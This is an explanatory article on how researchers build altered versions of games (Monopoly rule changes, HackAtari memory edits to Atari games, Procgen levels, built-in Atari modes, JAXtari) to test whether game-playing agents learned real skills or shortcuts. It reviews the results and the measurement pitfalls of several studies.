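# Testing game-playing agents with altered rules: how game variants are built and what they measure

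## What a changed game can test

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use games to measure how well a program makes decisions. Usually, a program trains on a game and then plays the same game for a score. Some researchers then change a rule, a goal, an object or an opponent and watch how the program plays. The original game is called the base game, and a changed copy is called a variant.

In standard Monopoly, each player collects $200 on passing Go. Researchers at the University of Southern California changed a digital version so that the player pays a wealth tax there instead, as one of them explained in The Conversation. A person who knows about the tax will probably keep some cash in hand when approaching Go, but a program that has learned to spend heavily on property may keep spending until it runs out of money.

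Peng, Balloch and Riedl (2021), in *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games*, measured a failure of this kind. After training on standard Monopoly, each of their two programs won about 48% of its games against a hand-coded opponent. When the researchers raised the price of some properties to $1,499, or cut the rent on some to zero, the win rate fell to about 25%. With further training on the changed game, both programs returned to about 50%. Peng and colleagues remark that "house rules", the changes that families or friends make to a board game, seldom trouble people who know the original. That is plausible, but they tested no human players.

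### The parts of a game

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard mathematical description of a game, which lets us say exactly what a variant changes. A state *s* is the whole situation at one moment. In Monopoly, it includes where the pieces stand, who owns what and how much cash each player holds. An action *a* is a choice open to the player, such as buying a property. The transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each possible next state *s′* after the player takes action *a* in state *s*. It covers most of what people call the rules, as well as the randomness of the dice. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) assigns a number to each step, for example 1 for a winning move and 0 for any other. A full description also needs the starting states and an observation function, which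 determines how much of the state the player sees and in what form.

| What researchers change | Example | Part of the game affected |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Players pay a tax at Go | Transition function |
| The goal | The first player to own four railroads wins | Reward function |
| An opponent | A rival who refuses all trades replaces one who accepts them | Transition function, from the tested player's side |
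| The layout | The walls of a maze stand in new places | Starting state |
| A colour | An enemy ship turns from red to blue | Observation function, if no rule depends on colour |

The wealth tax changes how much cash a player has after passing Go, but it doesn't change the reward, because the aim is still to bankrupt everyone else. Opponents are harder to classify. Kirk and colleagues point out that one can treat the other players as part of the transition function, since their replies help determine the next state, although researchers who study multiplayer games usually model them separately.

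Colour needs the qualification in the table because a Monopoly player may build houses only after acquiring every property of one colour. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives the example of Boardwalk and Park Place, the two blue properties and the most expensive on the board. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, the owner of each property can build on it at once. Turning both lime green looks like a larger change but makes almost no difference to play, because the two properties still share a colour.

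Changing different parts of a game tests different abilities. Jeen (2025), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term task generalisation for coping with a new reward alone, and dynamics generalisation for coping with new transitions alone. Researchers have studied some kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 games and simulated tasks in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 varied the states, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the transitions. Kirk and colleagues attribute this largely to engineering, since rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable rules.

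### Players, and why a good score can mislead

A player's policy maps what the player observes to the action it takes. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns its policy by playing many times and shifting towards the actions that brought more total reward. The resulting policy can be excellent but narrowly specialized to one game.

A language-model agent combines a model trained on large amounts of text with a harness, the software that gives the model observations, memory, tools and a way to act. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) holds the model's weights fixed throughout its tests, so anything the agent learns from one attempt reaches the next through the records that the harness keeps.

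Researchers change a game mainly because a high score can have more than one cause. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, argue that training and testing on an identical game hides an agent's reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that an agent can follow to earn reward in the base game but that is not what the task is about, as when an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. While the paddle and ball move together, an agent that follows either will score about the same. Researchers can find out which one it uses by altering the game so that the two no longer move together.

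### Playing well, noticing and improving

In their Monopoly study, Peng and colleagues measured three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others. The fall to 25% measures how well the programs played a variant straight away, and the return to 50% measures how far they improved with practice. In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether their system could report that the game had changed.

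A zero-shot test measures how well an agent plays a variant without further training. Researchers stop the agent's training, have it play both the base game and the variant, and compare the scores. Kirk and colleagues exclude any training on the test games and any data from them, but they allow an agent with a memory to adjust within a single play. The test is fair only if the player has some way to work out what to do. If the goal changes and neither the screen nor the instructions show the new one, even a perfect player of the base game can only guess. Some rule changes raise the same difficulty. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes variants of a grid world, a game played on a board of squares, including one where a door that was once unlocked now needs a particular key. The old policy will probably fail there, but that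 first failure is weak evidence of a poor agent, and what the agent does afterward is more informative.

Novelty detection means reporting that the game has changed and when it changed. In this research, a novelty is a change that breaks an assumption made by the agent or its designers. To test detection, researchers usually run trials that begin with the base game and switch to a variant at a point the agent does not know in advance. They have to count false alarms as well as delays, because an agent that raised the alarm at every step would never miss a change. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures delay from the moment a change first becomes observable and uses the unchanged game to count false alarms. Peng and colleagues' system detected 73.8% of the novelties that an outside team had devised and raised no false alarms.

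A changed game can test whether players notice the change, separately from whether they win. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) reports an experiment with 20 volunteers on Angry Birds, a game in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. The volunteers first played ten normal levels. They then had one attempt at each of 15 levels with changes such as pigs that fell more slowly than normal, and the researchers counted how many shots each player took to spot the change.

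However, detecting a change is trivial if it stops the old solution from working. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) point out in *NovPhy* that an agent playing their Angry Birds variants only has to notice that its usual shot fails. They suggest that a proper test of detection would use separate trials in which the old solution still works, but they did not include any because they were mainly interested in how agents recover.

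How often an agent detects a rule change can be a poor guide to how well it plays afterwards. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a Monopoly program in an evaluation run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The program won 76% of its games before any change. When the evaluators made their hardest changes to the positions and colour groups of properties, it correctly detected the change in only 32% of trials but won 82% of games. When they introduced their hardest new kinds of object or action, it detected the change in 48% of trials but won only 29% of games. The evaluators kept the exact changes secret, and the first group may have mattered little to the program's strategy, but ranking the two cases by detection rate would still have given the wrong order for how well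 it played.

Such cases also raise a question that *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) poses at the outset: does a noticeable change count as a novelty if it does not affect performance? It can, if a novelty is defined as a change that breaks one of the agent's assumptions. An agent that assumes the colours on a Monopoly board are permanent is wrong once Boardwalk and Park Place both turn green, even if it keeps winning.

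An agent adapts to a variant when it improves by playing it, so a test of adaptation needs repeated plays and a record of when the agent scored. Kejriwal and Thomas measure the share of games an agent wins over the whole period after a change, and the share it wins towards the end of that period. An agent that starts badly and recovers will do much better on the second measure. Researchers must also decide whether to tell the agent about the change. Gamage and colleagues allow for both options. In their "informed" tests, they tell the agent when the change happens, so a slow recovery cannot result from failing to notice it.

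The model with the highest average score does not necessarily improve the most. Li and colleagues gave language-model agents five or ten attempts at each of 20 games, and measured improvement by comparing the average score in the first two or three attempts with that in the last two or three. Among the models they ran in the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average over all attempts, 61.0 on a normalised scale, and improved by 23.0 points. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 and improved by 25.2. The difference in improvement is small, and a model that starts high has less room to rise. Comparing Kimi K3 with and without memory gives clearer evidence of learning. The model improved by 16.9 points when it could consult full records of its earlier attempts, and by 0.3 when each attempt began with no memory of the previous one.

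### New rules, new levels and new games

An older way to test whether an agent has learned more than one fixed course is to keep the rules and generate new levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on sets of levels of different sizes, then tested them on new levels without further training. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000.

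Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the method to 16 games, called Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In one experiment the researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in a traditional video game. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the researchers shuffled the levels. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still describes significant gaps in all 16 games for PPO, a widely used RL algorithm.

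New levels cannot expose every shortcut. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has learned to reach the right-hand end will collect it as reliably as one that has learned to look for coins. Testing on more levels from the same generator would not distinguish these agents, but moving the coin would. Blüml and colleagues also note that varied levels in CoinRun and Procgen do not prevent agents from learning the wrong policy.

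Rule variants also give researchers more control than Procgen levels do. A single random number, the seed, determines a Procgen level's layout, appearance and starting positions, so researchers can choose how many seeds to use but cannot change one feature while keeping the rest fixed. Kirk and colleagues criticise tests that rely wholly on seeds for this reason, and recommend combining generated levels with features that the experimenter can set directly. If a Monopoly variant changes only the payment at Go, a drop in the win rate must have something to do with that change.

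Researchers can also write a new game instead of changing a known one. This is useful for testing language models, whose training data includes a great deal about existing games. Li and colleagues argue that a model that improves at a familiar game may have learned a rule from play or may have drawn on its training. Their 20 text games therefore have hidden rules that the player must work out by acting, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, has a similar purpose. In half of the Learn2Play games, the characters, objects or layout also change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same, so an agent cannot succeed just by repeating a list of moves.

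A new game reduces the risk of recall but has no base game for comparison, so a low score may simply mean that the game is hard. With a variant, researchers know how well the same agent played before the change and can see whether its old habits help or hinder it. Kejriwal and Thomas note, however, that extreme rule changes may leave so little of the original game that the agent is in effect playing a different one, and its earlier win rate is then a poor guide to how well it should do.

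## Atari games altered through the emulator's memory

The games of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are the most common test in RL research. They run on an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. A software package called the Arcade Learning Environment lets a learning program read the screen and press the buttons. By 2020, RL programs had beaten the standard human scores on all the games in regular use, so another high score on an unaltered game is little evidence of what a program has learned. Variants could provide more evidence, but the games' source code is not public, so researchers cannot simply rewrite the lines that move the opponent in Pong.

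Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, got round this by editing the console's memory while the game runs. Their software, also called HackAtari, initially offered 50 variants of 16 games. A year later, Blüml and colleagues, including several from the original group, reported more than 224 variants of more than 33 games.

### How to change a game without its code

An Atari game stores the position, colour and speed of its objects as numbers in memory cells. Earlier projects worked out what these cells hold in many games, so that software could list the objects on the screen. HackAtari writes to the cells as well as reading them. In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. Cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and writing 0 to them all turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number to them all makes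 the cars travel at the same speed and stay in line.

HackAtari repeats an edit like this at every step because the game program would soon overwrite it. Other changes, such as loading a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man or moving the player's starting position, need only one edit, when the game resets.

HackAtari can also replace a game's reward without altering its memory. Skiing is very hard to learn because the console gives a single combined score at the end of a run. Memory cell 107 counts down from 32 as the skier passes the gates, so Delfosse and colleagues provide a function of a few lines that gives the agent 100 points whenever the number in that cell changes.

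Memory edits take almost no computing time, so an agent can train on a variant about as fast as on the base game. But they can't change the rules themselves, because those are in the game's program. To change how an opponent behaves, researchers have to let the program move the opponent and then overwrite the result.

### Pong with a lazy opponent

In Pong, the program moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, so an agent can rely on the shortcut of watching that paddle instead of the ball.

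This shortcut is hard to discover by looking at the agent. Researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affected a decision. For agents trained on Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that understood the game, but they do not show how the agent used each object. Blüml and colleagues point out that, on the base game, an agent that relies on the paddle has a perfect score, consistent actions and maps that look right.

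In the "lazy enemy" variant, the opponent's paddle stops following the ball after returning it and stays still until the agent has hit the ball back.

To build the variant, Delfosse and colleagues find the ball's direction by comparing its current position with its position one step earlier. While the ball is moving towards the agent, they write the opponent's old vertical position back into memory, so the opponent's paddle stays where it was when it touched the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, they stop writing and the program moves the paddle as usual. The 2025 version reads the ball's horizontal speed from a memory cell instead of comparing positions.

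The hard part is choosing which memory cell to overwrite. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50, and someone who only watched the values could pick either. The program uses the value in cell 21, so overwriting it holds the paddle still. Overwriting cell 50 does nothing, because the program never uses that value and replaces it at the next step. A cell that matches an object's position may only be a copy, which can be checked by changing the value and seeing whether the object moves.

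### Why make a game easier?

Delfosse and colleagues sort their variants by what researchers might use them for. Some change only colours, such as by making the cars in Freeway black. Others change how the game behaves, such as by making all the cars move at the same speed. A third group makes a game easier so that an agent can learn it in stages, for example by keeping the cars in Freeway still. The last group changes the reward.

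In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who climbs to reach her joey while monkeys punch her and throw coconuts. One variant removes the monkeys and the coconuts. Another keeps them but gives a larger reward for reaching the joey and a smaller one for punching monkeys. In Space Invaders, the player shoots at descending aliens from behind shields. HackAtari can remove the shields or shift them sideways by one or three pixels. Blüml and colleagues say people often fail to notice the shift.

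Blüml and colleagues test Atari agents on simplifications, variants on which they expect people to do at least as well as on the base game. Earlier tests often used harder variants, where a lower score proves little because people do worse too. If people do no worse on a variant but an agent's score collapses, added difficulty cannot explain the collapse. Blüml and colleagues conclude that such an agent relied on shortcuts and never learned the skills the game requires.

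The argument is stronger evidence that something is wrong with the agent than of what is wrong. People who start playing Boxing already know that a boxer who turns red is still a boxer. An agent that has only controlled a white boxer has no evidence either way, and may fail to locate its boxer on the screen. That failure would show that its policy is narrow, but not necessarily that it followed a misleading cue, as the Pong agents did.

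A variant that is no harder for people may still be harder for this kind of program. One way to check is to train a second agent of the same kind on the variant and see how well it can do. The 2024 study included this check.

### The 2024 results

Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million frames with PPO, a common RL algorithm also used in the Procgen tests. They tested agents trained on the base game in both versions, and agents trained on the variant only in the variant. At least three people per game practised the base game until they felt comfortable, played it for five minutes and then switched to a variant they had never seen. The table gives average scores.

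| Variant | PPO trained on base game: score there | The same PPO agents on the variant | PPO trained on variant: score there | People on base game | People on variant | Random play on variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway, aligned cars | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
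| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Frostbite, static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59.4 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

PPO did worse on all nine variants, while people did better on eight. The exception was Boxing, where the variant removes the use of one arm and so doesn't simplify the game.

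The clearest case is Pong, where PPO's score fell from 16.0 to −12.6 against the lazy opponent. An agent trained against that opponent reached 18.1, so the variant is no harder for PPO than the base game, and the first agent must have learned something that stopped working when the opponent's paddle stopped moving. The human players lost badly both before and after the change, scoring −12.2 on the variant. PPO's final score was within half a point of theirs, so the evidence against PPO is how far its score fell.

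In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating blocks of ice to build an igloo. When the blocks stopped moving, the score of a PPO agent trained on the original game fell only from 313 to 265. PPO agents trained on the still blocks scored 991, so the first agent had failed to take advantage of a much easier game, despite its small drop in score.

The human averages are rough. In Frostbite, the standard deviation was 19,120 around a mean of 29,360. In Donkey Kong, every participant reached 50,000, a cap the researchers imposed because without barrels the player had no natural way to die and could keep collecting points.

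### Putting a number on the drop

A fall of 11 points is large in Freeway and trivial in Space Invaders. To compare games, Blüml and colleagues calculate the performance change:

performance change = [(*V* − *v*) − (*B* − *b*)] / |*B* − *b*|

*B* and *V* are the player's scores on the base game and the variant, and *b* and *v* are the scores of random play on each. A result of −100% means the player does no better than random play on the variant, and +100% means its lead over random play has doubled.

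When the cars in Freeway were aligned, PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 20.4. Random play scores 0 on both versions. PPO's performance change is (20.4 − 31.4) / 31.4, or −35%. The human players' score rose from 21.7 to 22.4, a change of +3%.

In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, accounting for random play greatly affects the calculated change in performance. Random play scores about −20.6 on the base game and −20.1 against the lazy opponent. PPO's lead over random play shrank from 36.6 points to 7.5, a change of −80%. Without the random scores, the calculation would give −179%, which has no sensible meaning.

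The formula can still give misleading results. In the 2025 study, people averaged −2.75 on Boxing and −0.93 on a variant in which their boxer was red, while random play scored 1.50 and 1.06. People did worse than random play on both, but the formula gives them a gain of 53% because the gap was smaller on the variant.

It also assumes that a point is worth the same in both versions. In one variant of Asterix, a game about collecting objects, random play scored 2,063 instead of 219, which suggests that each object was worth roughly ten times as many points. The formula gives human players a gain of about 1,500% on this variant. If every object was worth ten times as many points, dividing the variant's scores by ten reduces that gain to about 60%.

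### More algorithms and more people

Blüml and colleagues extended the test to six algorithms that learn from screen pixels. Four of them, DQN, MDQN, C51 and i-DQN, estimate how much reward each action will bring and choose the action with the highest estimate. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly, and IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. Most of the agents came from public collections, and nearly all had trained for 200 million frames. The researchers tested them on 17 games and their variants without further training.

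For 15 of the games, they also recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played only one game, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes of the base game for a score, and 15 minutes of the variant. The researchers avoided professional gamers because they might do well on any game, so their scores would be a poor measure of how they adapt.

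The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. The first figure is probably right, because 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, according to the appendix. The number of variants is also inconsistent: it is 30 in the text but 32 in a caption and in the full list. The preprint's record shows only the version that Blüml and colleagues submitted on 27 May 2025, so these discrepancies have not been corrected there. Blüml and colleagues also presented the work at two workshops that year.

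The table shows eight of the 15 comparisons, with each score on the base game followed by the score on the variant.

| Variant | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Pong, lazy enemy | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −20.6 → −20.6 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 138 → 126 |
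| Boxing, red player | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 1.5 → 1.1 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 244 → 202 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 13 → 0 |

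By the researchers' measure, people improved on 13 of the 15 games. Every algorithm's performance fell overall, but not on the same variants. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels reduced DQN's lead over random play by 91% and PPO's by only 19%.

IMPALA was the most robust of the six. It lost only 10% of its lead over random play in Pong, which suggests that it did not depend on the opponent's paddle, and it crossed the road in Freeway slightly more often once the cars had stopped. Its average across all the variants stayed above expert human level.

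Yet IMPALA also lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the comparison with people. The average doesn't show this, partly because it is an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results. A few total failures, such as Kangaroo and Seaquest, therefore barely affect it.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects data and updates its policy may explain its results. They do not test this, and IMPALA also had a more complex neural network than most of the other agents, which could explain the results too. Comparing IMPALA with PPO doesn't show which explanation is right, because the paper describes PPO's network as the simpler one in the main text but as one like IMPALA's in the appendix.

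### Agents that start from objects

If pixel-based agents fail because they rely on the wrong details of the picture, giving them a list of objects might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several object-based agents. Some received a simplified screen with the background removed, and others received the objects' positions as numbers. One of the latter, SCoBots, chooses its actions with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the objects.

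Colour changes had almost no effect on an agent that was given only the outlines of objects. In Boxing, it scored 96 with or without the player turned red, while the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 to −1 when the colour changed. This fits the suspicion that the pixel-based agents lost track of their own boxer.

Changes to how objects behave still caused trouble. In Pong against the lazy opponent, the score of SCoBots went from 16 to 17, but the score of a neural network that received the objects as numbers fell from 19 to −20. That network received the ball's position directly and still lost nearly every point, so an agent can evidently rely on the wrong object even when it has information about the right one.

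SCoBots' scores fell the least of all the agents', dropping by under 30% on nine of the 15 games. But its scores on the base games were often low already. It scored 21 on the base version of Breakout, where PPO scored 391, and 116 on Amidar, where PPO scored 1,052. A policy that plays a game badly may keep its score on a variant because it never used much of what the researchers changed.

### Did people take the same test?

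The simplification argument depends on the human results, and people did not play under the same conditions as the agents.

The researchers froze the agents' policies before the test, so the agents could not learn from the variant. People could learn throughout their 15 minutes on it, and their scores include all the games they played in that time. Their scores therefore partly measure adaptation, whereas the agents' scores measure only zero-shot performance. Unfreezing the agents would probably not have changed much, because 15 minutes at the console's 60 frames a second is 54,000 frames, and these algorithms had needed 200 million to learn the base game. A fairer comparison would use only each person's first game on the variant. Blüml and colleagues should be able to make this comparison, because the study's software logged every action and reward.

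Everyone also played the variant last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the base game, and as beginners they were probably still improving. Some of the gain on the variant may come from practice that would have raised their scores on the base game too. The usual remedy is to have half the participants play the variant first, or to have a separate group play the base game twice.

Practice is unlikely to explain the largest gains. People doubled their score in Freeway when the cars stopped, and scored five times as much in Kangaroo without the monkeys. But practice could easily explain the small gains in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, where the 95% confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. The intervals overlap in nine of the 15 games, which is not surprising with only about eight people per game. Because the same people played both versions, analysing each person's change could give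 a more precise comparison. The averages alone do not show that all 15 variants are simplifications.

Two of them look doubtful on the study's own figures. In Bank Heist, people's scores fell slightly, a performance change of −5%. The variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player but gives a larger reward for each robbery, and Blüml and colleagues say it could help or hurt depending on how well someone evades the police. All the pixel-based agents they tested on it scored 0, possibly because the extra police made the game harder.

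In Ms. Pac-Man, people's performance fell by 37% when the maze changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants were tired, since most had already begun to do worse between the practice and the first scored session. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe route through the first maze that didn't work in the second. If so, people made the same kind of mistake that Delfosse and colleagues describe in PPO, following a remembered pattern instead of learning to navigate. The agents' performance still fell far more, by between 67% and 98%. In the 2024 study, people's average score rose on a new maze, but with so few players and such varied scores, the two results don't really conflict.

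People also had the advantage of reading a page that explained the game's aim, scoring and controls before they played. The agents had only the screen and the score.

### When the points disappear

That difference matters most in Kangaroo. The base game awards points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys earned agents 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the manual's stated aim of rescuing the joey, and the agents learned to fight. The "no danger" variant removes the monkeys and with them the agents' main source of points. A person who has read the manual will climb to the top unhindered, but an agent trained on the score has had little incentive to go there.

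In the 2024 table, PPO scored 0 on this variant and on Donkey Kong without barrels, even after training on them. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents had not seen any reward for reaching the end of the level. Random play also scored 0 on both variants, so an agent learning from scratch, by trying actions more or less at random, may never earn the first point it needs to improve. Removing the enemies makes the game easier for people who know where to go, but it may make the game close to impossible for a program that learns by trial and error.

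Delfosse and colleagues built another Kangaroo variant to test whether the distance to the reward was the problem. It removes the dangers and starts the player on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey. Agents trained on it learned to reach the joey. So PPO could learn the task, and it failed on the "no danger" variant because it never found the reward.

This changes how to interpret the zeros in the 2025 study. The Kangaroo result is a sign that the agents' goals differ from people's, as Blüml and colleagues say, but the agents were doing well at what the score rewarded. They pursued the goal that earned the most points, and the researchers then removed it. An agent that watches the wrong paddle in Pong, by contrast, has learned a poor way to reach the right goal.

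Seaquest has the same problem. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. Without enemies, the only way to score is to bring up six divers. Delfosse and colleagues report that PPO failed to learn this variant too. In River Raid, where the player flies a fighter jet, one variant allows shooting only at obstacles that the player cannot avoid. The score for random play fell from 1,534 to 520 in this variant, and DQN's fell from 14,030 to 757. A sharp fall in the random score suggests that a variant has removed easy points along with the difficulty. The 2025 study did not train agents on the variants, so it had no other way to separate these two effects.

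Freeway with stopped cars largely avoids this objection. The goal and the reward stay the same, random play does no worse, and human players improved too much for practice to explain it. Yet DQN fell from 27 crossings to none. This result is among the hardest in the 2025 study to explain by anything other than a flaw in what the agent had learned.

Where the cars stop also affects the scores. The researchers tested a second version with the cars stopped at the edge. PPO scored 39 on it, compared with 8 when the cars stopped elsewhere, and MDQN rose from almost 0 to 40, but IMPALA fell from 35 to 11. The two versions therefore support opposite conclusions about which algorithm copes with stationary traffic. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their variants have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop in score hard to interpret. They also expect that researchers may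 begin to tune agents to the variants as they become popular.

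## Atari variants used for retraining, and Atari games rewritten in open code

An agent that fails a zero-shot test may still have learned something useful from the base game. Researchers test for this by fine-tuning the agent, which means continuing its training on the variant. If it masters the variant with less practice than an untrained agent needs, its earlier training has helped.

### Variants built into the cartridges

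Many Atari cartridges included variants of their games. Players chose a game mode and a difficulty level with switches on the console, and since 2018 the Arcade Learning Environment has let programs set both. In Space Invaders, the difficulty switch widens the player's cannon, which makes it easier to hit, and the modes can make the aliens invisible or their bombs faster.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling tried a few of these settings from four games in a 2018 study of DQN. According to *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022), the study argued that DQN can do well on a new variant, both immediately and after fine-tuning, if researchers regularise it during training. Regularisation discourages a neural network from fitting its training data too closely. In the 2018 study, it led the network to learn more general features,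 which fine-tuning could build on.

Rusu and colleagues then tested every variant of three of those games, with 32 variants of Space Invaders, 24 of Breakout and 16 of Freeway. They used Rainbow-IQN, a successor to DQN. On each variant, they scored an agent trained only on the base game, then fine-tuned it for 10 million steps and scored it again. They also trained a new agent on the variant for 10 million steps. They needed this comparison because some variants are quick to learn, and a fine-tuned agent might do well on those without help from its earlier training.

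Fine-tuning produced the best of the three scores on most variants. The new agents also did well on Freeway and, to some extent, on Breakout, so the earlier training explains less of the fine-tuned agents' success on those games.

To put all the variants on one scale, Rusu and colleagues divided each score by that of agents trained on the variant for 200 million steps, so the results depend on how well those agents learned. In Timed Breakout, the player has to clear a wall of bricks as fast as possible. The ball moves exactly as in ordinary Breakout, but the screen shows the time instead of the score. Agents trained on ordinary Breakout played some of these variants better than agents that had trained on them for just as long, so a score above 100% can mean that the comparison agents learned badly. The same caution applies to any study that trains a second agent on a variant to measure its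 difficulty. A high score shows that the variant can be learned, but a low score may be due to the algorithm rather than the variant.

Atari's designers offered the changes in every combination, so Rusu and colleagues could estimate the effects of each change alone and of several together. In all three games, the effect of one change depended on which others were present. Results from testing an agent separately on fast bombs and on invisible aliens would therefore be poor predictors of how well it plays with both.

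The effect of making objects invisible also varied by game. Agents learned Space Invaders much less well when the aliens were invisible, but learned Breakout about as well with an invisible wall as with a visible one.

Freeway's difficulty switch shows why it is useful to test agents both with and without retraining. The switch determines whether a car knocks the chicken back one lane or all the way to the kerb. Agents trained on one setting scored about as well as agents trained on the other. But when agents trained on the base game played the variants without retraining, the switch made a statistically significant difference, though a much smaller one than heavier traffic did.

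These variants were meant to be harder for people, so a low zero-shot score alone is not evidence that an agent learned a shortcut. Rusu and colleagues also report results for the best three agents from a search over training settings, so their scores are probably somewhat higher than a typical training run would give.

### Training on several variants

An agent often did better on a variant after training on a different variant than after training on the base game, especially when the target variant combined many changes. This raises the question of whether an agent should train on several variants from the start.

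Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an IMPALA agent on several of a game's built-in variants, then fine-tuned it on the remaining ones, which it had never seen. IMPALA was the most robust of the six pixel-based algorithms in the 2025 study of simplifications. The total amount of initial training was fixed, so an agent that trained on more variants spent less time on each. Agents trained on more variants still generalised better, so the benefit came from variety rather than extra practice.

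The advantage could persist even after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, which is as much training as many Atari agents get in total. An earlier workshop version of the study reported that the advantage could be larger after fine-tuning than before, and suggested that the score after fine-tuning may be the better measure of generalisation. The published version states the finding more cautiously.

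Whether to use the zero-shot score or the score after retraining depends on what researchers want to measure. A Pong agent that has learned to follow the opponent's paddle will do badly at first against a lazy opponent, but it might recover quickly with training. Its final score would then not reflect the shortcut that the zero-shot test had revealed. However, the zero-shot score may underestimate how much of an agent's knowledge is reusable.

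Taiga and colleagues also found that the small neural networks commonly used for Atari were inadequate for this kind of training, and that larger networks became critical to good performance as the number of variants grew. If an agent gains little from varied training, its network may be too small.

Other researchers have trained on different games instead of variants of one game. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a network trained on 10 million steps of play from 50 Atari games. Training it to identify objects and track how a scene changes over time helped it perform in a range of other environments.

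### Rewriting the games

The built-in variants are limited to what Atari's designers thought of, and HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limits by rewriting the games from scratch. Its open-source software contains 45 Atari games written in Python with JAX, a library that runs numerical programs on graphics processors (GPUs).

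In Kangaroo, for example, HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing but cannot move the ladders, because the console does not keep the ladders' positions in memory. In JAXtari, these positions are ordinary values in the code. Its ready-made variants flip the ladders to the other side of the screen, move them to the centre or add a fourth to each level. Researchers can use these variants to test whether an agent has learned to look for a ladder or only to walk to a particular spot and press "up".

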